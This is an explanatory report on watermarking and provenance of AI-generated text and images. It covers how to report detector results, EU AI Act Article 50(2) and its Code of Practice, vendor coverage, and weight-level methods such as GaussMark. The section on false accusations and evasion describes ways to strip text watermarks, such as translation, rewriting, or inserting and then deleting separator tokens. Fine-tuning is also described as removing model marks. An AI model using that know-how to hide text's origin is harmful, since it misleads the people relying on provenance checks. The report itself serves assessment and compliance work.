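A defensible report names the detector, states its error rates for similar content and limits the conclusion to what the test measured. For a positive result on text, an assessor could write:

> OpenAI's detector found an OpenAI watermark in this 400-token passage. At the setting we used, it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts. The result is evidence that an OpenAI model produced or edited at least some of the wording. It does not show who used the model, how much of the text the model wrote or whether the text is accurate.

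The assessor should also report any reason for suspicion that existed before the test, because a positive result on one of 1,000 routinely screened essays is much weaker evidence of AI use than the same result on an essay that already looked doubtful. In either case, it would be wrong to conclude from a 1% false-positive rate that there is a 99% chance that AI wrote the essay, because that rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags.

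For a negative result:

> OpenAI's detector did not find an OpenAI watermark in this passage. A person may have written it, or it may have come from another company's model, an OpenAI model with watermarking turned off, or watermarked text that someone later edited.

An assessor who ran several detectors should list all of them, including the ones that found nothing, and give the combined false-positive rate.

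## Judging what a vendor provides, and why many provide little

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act is the main legal standard for a vendor's marks. It requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their marking methods must work well, survive changes, give dependable results and be compatible with other providers' methods, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". What counts as feasible depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

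The qualification helps a provider whose text watermark disappears after translation, because translation generally removes current text watermarks. It helps a provider with no text watermark much less, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a large service can add one.

Article 50(2), which the Italian compliance publisher Certifico (2026) reprints in full, exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. A missing mark on proofread text is therefore not a sign that the vendor broke the law.

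The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Providers don't have to mark content that was already available before 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

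### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns the article's general terms into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission warns that regulators may send them more requests for information.

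The Code uses "will" for binding measures and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Readers can use this wording to tell whether a vendor advertising a measure is offering something extra or only doing what it signed up to.

| Subject | Signatories must | Signatories may choose to |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark | Record the system, the company and the time |
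| Plain text longer than 200 tokens | Add a watermark | Log the output as well |
| Detection | Offer a detector for every mark, free in most cases | Add a detector that works without a mark |
| Robustness | Test against ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | Bring in outside testers |
| Open-weight models | Warn users in the documentation against removing metadata marks | Build a watermark into the model |

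Plain text needs only one mark because it can't carry metadata. The 200-token limit is about 150 words, and OpenAI's textGrain results showed that detection is still inconsistent at that length.

Because of this weakness, the Code lets providers restrict access to text detectors to verified experts until better detectors exist. It also includes protections that are useful to people in a dispute. Anyone who runs a detector can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the content and the time of the test. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still find the old marks. A provider that shuts down its own detector without a replacement must hand it to the regulators.

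The Code's largest gap is that it sets no minimum detection rate. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates", but they can rely on their own tests until regulators recognise common benchmarks. The Code doesn't require providers to publish the results. Two signatories could therefore have very different detection rates, and a buyer might not find out. Even under the Code's own terms, signing isn't conclusive evidence of legal compliance.

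Developers of open-weight models have few duties. Article 50(2) applies to whoever provides an AI system, such as a chatbot, and doesn't directly bind a developer that releases only a model. The Code's first draft, from December 2025, suggested encoding marks in open-weight models during training (summarised in Cooley's *EU AI Act*, 2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm review, notes that the final version softened the requirements for models. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had asked the drafters to strengthen them.

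### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a free public detector. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also bars sites that host models for download from knowingly offering systems that don't add the disclosure. This ban could put more pressure on open-weight image models than the EU's rules do.

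China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025. Services must add a visible label to many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and record the provider in the file's metadata. The rules encourage but do not require hidden watermarks. A user who copies only the body of a chatbot's answer leaves both the label and the metadata behind, so the rules produce little evidence of where plain text came from.

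### Who marks what in late 2026

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

*How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that signing the Code is separate from shipping a mark. The table shows what the companies have deployed or announced. A buyer should ask the vendor about any entry marked "Unclear".

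| Developer | Text watermark | Image watermark | Content Credentials | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in Gemini | SynthID | Yes | Prototype on its Kaggle hub |
| OpenAI | textGrain, by default only in the EU | SynthID | Yes | None known |
| Anthropic | Version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | None listed | Yes, on supported files | Doesn't release Claude's weights |
| Meta | TextSeal published, use in products unclear | Announced in 2023, current coverage unclear | Evidence conflicts | None known, though NVIDIA signs a copy of Llama 3.1 |
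| Microsoft | Claude's mark in Microsoft Foundry, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Announced for Bing images in 2023 | None known |
| xAI | No public documentation known | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Mistral | TextOrca, announced in December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though services in China must add metadata labels | None known |

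OpenAI's entry doesn't show the large differences between its products. Developers anywhere can turn on the text watermark in the API, which lets their own software use a model, but only for selected models. OpenAI warns that coverage for images can vary by product and model.

Anthropic applies its text watermark to all supported models, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. However, it lists six older models whose watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. These settings are temperature, top_k (which limits the choice to the k most probable tokens) and top_p (which limits it to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen probability).

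Anthropic doesn't explain the problem, but these settings can remove the choices between words that a watermark needs. Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to 88% and 12%, which reduces the entropy to about 0.52 bits. With top_k set to 1, only "overcast" remains, so the watermark key can't affect which word is chosen.

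Anthropic also appears to do less for image files than the Code requires. The Code requires both a watermark and metadata, but Anthropic lists only Content Credentials for files such as PNGs and JPEGs, and a screenshot would remove them.

The evidence on Meta is contradictory. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Meta applies C2PA metadata, but the Meta image in the September test files of *Drowning in AI Slop* had only unsigned metadata. Meta's products may differ, or the company may have been partway through a change.

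### Audits of adoption

In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) checked 50 widely used image generators. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in nine (18%). These figures predate the EU's deadline, so they are a baseline for measuring its effect and can't show who complies now.

The September 2026 test files suggest that several large companies now add both signed metadata and a watermark, but one image from each isn't evidence of what dozens of smaller generators do. Repeating the 50-system audit after 2 December would be more informative.

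Text is harder to audit from outside, because confirming a watermark normally requires the provider's detector. A vendor could claim to watermark its text but turn the watermark off for some customers, who would have trouble noticing. An auditor with access to the detector could check by running it on text collected through ordinary accounts in several countries.

The evidence for weights is even weaker. Casper and colleagues' review of model documentation is only indirect evidence, and none of the studies covered here counted how many popular models come with a valid signature from their developer.

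### Fear of losing users

By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark and detector ready for about a year but was divided over whether to release them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI in 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

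This is good evidence that the company had a commercial reason to wait, but weaker evidence that 30% of users would have left. People don't always do what they say in a survey, and using a product less isn't the same as abandoning it. The question also covered only the case where a rival had no watermark. EU law now requires rivals to mark their text too, which removes much of the disadvantage there.

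Outside the EU the disadvantage remains, and OpenAI has left ChatGPT's text watermark off there. It may fear losing users, or it may simply be doing what the law requires. Anthropic's worldwide watermark doesn't settle the question. Anthropic says it applied the watermark globally because it had no durable way to limit it by region, and it is still considering other approaches.

The difference between the two companies could help test whether users object to watermarks. If many users outside Europe do, some should have moved from Claude to ChatGPT since August. Other changes, such as new models and prices, would make the effect hard to isolate.

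### False accusations and easy evasion

OpenAI also said in 2024 that a text watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, as Hamamoto recounts. A lower false-positive rate wouldn't solve this problem, because even when the detector correctly finds the watermark in a student's essay, a teacher could wrongly conclude that the student hadn't done the thinking.

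These worries are a good reason to restrict a detector and explain its results carefully. They are a weaker reason to have no watermark, since a provider can add one and limit who can check for it. OpenAI now does this in the EU. Some risk remains, because approved organisations can also misread a result.

The company's other objection in 2024 was that its watermark was easy to defeat. It survived small changes in wording, but users could remove it by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or asking the model to put a special character between words and then deleting it.

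The last trick works because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens. Suppose the model writes "The * weather * today * was", where each word and each star is one token and the window is four tokens long. The choice of "was" depended on the key and the window "weather * today *". After the user deletes the stars, the tokens before "was" are different, so the detector computes an unrelated number. The same happens throughout the text, so the score falls to about chance level. A watermark that ignored special characters would block this version, but a user could ask for ordinary words as separators instead.

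A watermark that is easy to evade is less useful against determined cheats, but it can still identify text copied by the many people who don't try to hide its origin. A provider can also use it to recognise its own output when collecting training data.

### Cost, and companies that don't control sampling

Computing cost is a poor explanation for why large providers offer little. InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark adds no tokens, delay or charge. Google DeepMind measured a 0.57% increase in generation time. If cost rises in line with time, a company that spends €1 million on generating text would spend about €5,700 more.

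The fixed costs are larger. A provider has to test the watermark on different subjects and languages, protect the key, run a detector and decide which outside experts may use it. These tasks take similar effort whether the service has ten thousand users or a hundred million, so they are a greater burden for a small company.

The Code reduces this burden by letting providers use someone else's watermark and detector, and by letting those with fewer than a million monthly users charge for unusually heavy use of an expensive detector. Sharing is already common for images and sound. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners. A small image company therefore has less excuse for adding no mark than it had two years ago.

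Text is harder to watermark for companies that build on another company's model. Suppose a firm sells a program that drafts letters using text from OpenAI's API. The firm receives the text only after it has been generated, so it can't add a watermark that works by influencing the choice of tokens. It has to ask OpenAI to turn one on, and OpenAI offers this only for selected models.

The firm could have a second model rewrite each letter with a watermark, but this would cost extra and could introduce errors, such as changing an important term. Lack of access to sampling therefore reasonably explains a missing text watermark if the upstream model doesn't offer one. It doesn't excuse missing image marks, because a company can add those to the finished picture.

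Under the AI Act, a firm that provides the letter-writing program remains responsible for marking its output even if another company runs the model. OpenAI says business customers can easily preserve its embedded signals, and it offers an API for checking them. A buyer should still test the final product, because the program might lose metadata when it converts images to another format, or edit the text before displaying it.

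### No shared detector

A small vendor has little reason to watermark if nobody will check for its mark. Today, a fact-checker who finds a suspicious picture has to upload it to each AI provider's detector in turn, as IPTC (2026) notes. Few people will do this for dozens of providers.

Signatories to the Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can choose between several designs:

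- a standard interface that sends a file to the relevant detectors and returns results in a common form
- a public "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use
- a detector that a group of providers runs together and other signatories can join
- another solution that achieves comparable results.

A signpost would save time and reduce false alarms, because a checker could run one detector instead of twenty. However, it might not last as long as the watermark. If each signpost identifies one of 100 providers, it needs at least seven bits, and the checker has to recover all of them. Recovering seven bits reliably from a short email is harder than testing for one known watermark. The public could also read the signpost, which might help someone remove or forge it.

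Without a shared detector, a new mark has limited value to outsiders. That doesn't explain why a provider would withhold its own detector, or why it would leave Content Credentials off its images when compatible readers already exist.

### Little demand for proof that weights are unmodified

Article 50(2) applies to what AI systems produce and doesn't require developers to sign weights, publish hashes or let customers check which model answered a query. The Code's signed metadata covers generated files, not model files. A vendor can therefore mark every image it generates and still give customers no way to detect a substituted model.

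Other parts of the AI Act require providers of some systems to protect those systems from attack. A company can try to meet such duties with internal access controls and monitoring, which don't help a customer check a downloaded file.

Signed weights are scarce, probably because few buyers refuse to use an unsigned model. Technical difficulty isn't the obstacle, since a developer can sign a release with free software, and NVIDIA and IBM already sign many of theirs. A large customer could create demand by making a signature a condition of purchase.

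Checks on hosted models require more from the vendor. To let an auditor replay answers, the vendor must keep logs and give the auditor access to the weights. The replay could also expose swaps, bugs or undisclosed quantization. A vendor with nothing to hide may still refuse because giving access to the weights is a security risk, so refusal alone isn't evidence of substitution.

### Watermarks in open-weight models

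When someone runs an open-weight model, their own software turns the model's scores into words. The usual text watermark is added at that step, so it isn't part of the weights. Google has published SynthID-Text for Hugging Face's software, for example, but users who don't want a watermark can simply not turn it on, or run the model with another program.

Image models have had the same problem. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which introduced the watermark of that name, notes that users could disable Stable Diffusion's original watermark by removing one line of code.

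Including a compulsory watermarking program with the weights wouldn't help much. Users could edit the program, and it would have to contain the key. Anyone who found the key could use it to forge the developer's mark.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, however, controls the software that picks the tokens, so it can add a watermark with its own secret key. If it provides a chatbot in the EU, the fact that the weights are public doesn't excuse a missing watermark.

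To mark text that other people generate with the weights, a developer has to change the weights. One approach is to train the model on watermarked text until it learns the key's word preferences, as happens by accident in distillation. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Chenchen Gu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn to produce watermarked text without a special sampling program. Further training on ordinary text removed this ability.

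The weather example shows why. Suppose the developer teaches the model to write "grey" instead of "overcast" 88% of the time after certain words. Ordinary text doesn't follow the developer's key, so it may use the two words equally often there. Each new example pulls the model back towards 50%.

Implanted fingerprints avoid this pressure because ordinary training text almost never contains the secret prompt. This helps explain why more than 60% of Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints survived fine-tuning. An assessor can use fingerprints to identify a model they can query, but not to show that the model wrote a particular email, because the email contains no answer to the secret prompt.

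Another approach adds secret random noise to some of the weights. *GaussMark* (2025), by Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, replaces the original weights θ with θ + ξ, where ξ is noise with standard deviation σ. The developer keeps θ and ξ secret and publishes only their sum. To test a text, the detector calculates

s = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_θ(text)⟩ / (σ · ‖∇ log p_θ(text)‖)

The gradient, ∇, shows how to change each weight in θ to make the text more probable. The score measures how closely those changes line up with the secret noise, ξ. Text written without the marked model is unrelated to ξ, so its score follows a standard bell curve. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because the noise slightly influenced every word choice.

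This method needs no cooperation from the user, since the published model already contains the noise. But the detector has to run the original model on each text, and a user can still fine-tune the marked model.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), by Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, tested existing methods against common modifications such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging, and concluded that they weren't durable. This supports the decision to leave model-level watermarks optional in the Code. A requirement would have produced marks that survive in unmodified copies but often disappear in the fine-tuned copies people share. Even so, a weak mark could help trace text from users who run the original release and don't try to hide the text's origin.

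Image models offer somewhat better prospects because users often fine-tune only the part that removes noise. A mark in the separate image decoder, such as Stable Signature, can survive that training. But a determined user can replace the decoder with a compatible unmarked one or fine-tune it. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the decoder removed the mark while preserving image quality.

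### Reading a vendor's claims

A single accuracy figure can be misleading. If 1% of the texts in a test carry a watermark, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A useful report gives the detection rate, the false-positive rate, the length and subject of the texts, and any changes made to them before the test.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's earlier watermark was 99.9% effective when the model had produced enough new text. A school can't use that figure to predict how the detector would perform on a 150-word answer. OpenAI's later results for textGrain are less impressive but much more useful, because they include the text length, the false-positive target and the effect of replacing words.

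A buyer can also run a small test before signing a contract. If the vendor's detector finds the watermark in all of 300 independent, unedited passages generated for the buyer's normal work, the true detection rate for such passages is probably at least 99%. The buyer should generate the passages through the product it will use, with the same settings and in the same country. It should also test copies edited the way its staff would normally edit them, and separately test human-written passages for false alarms.

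Answering the following questions requires evidence that another assessor could check. A statement that the vendor "supports C2PA" or "has signed the Code" wouldn't be enough for any of them.

| Question for the vendor | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which outputs do you mark? | A dated list of products, models, countries and file types, including what is off by default, plus sample outputs that the buyer can test |
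| Does the text watermark work with our settings? | Detection rates at the temperature, top_k and top_p values that the buyer uses |
| How often is the detector wrong? | Detection and false-positive rates for similar texts or pictures, with the number of samples and the threshold |
| What survives editing? | Results at the same threshold after rewording, translation, compression, screenshots and AI editing, as relevant |
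| Can someone forge your mark? | Results of forgery tests, with details of what the attackers knew, and an account of how the company protects its keys |
| Who can check a result? | Written access terms for the detector, its data retention policy and a sample of the signed report that a user can download |
| Will old marks remain detectable? | A commitment to support them after an upgrade, and a test with content from an earlier version |
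| Whose model do you use, and who adds the marks? | The upstream company's documentation and a test of output from the finished product |
| Are these the original weight files? | A signature covering every file, the expected signer's identity and, for a converted model, a record that lets others repeat the conversion |
| Does your service run the model you name? | Hardware attestation, or an outside audit that replays randomly chosen answers, with notice of any model changes |
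| Which model did you build on? | The parent's name and hash, the licence, and saved versions or logs from training |
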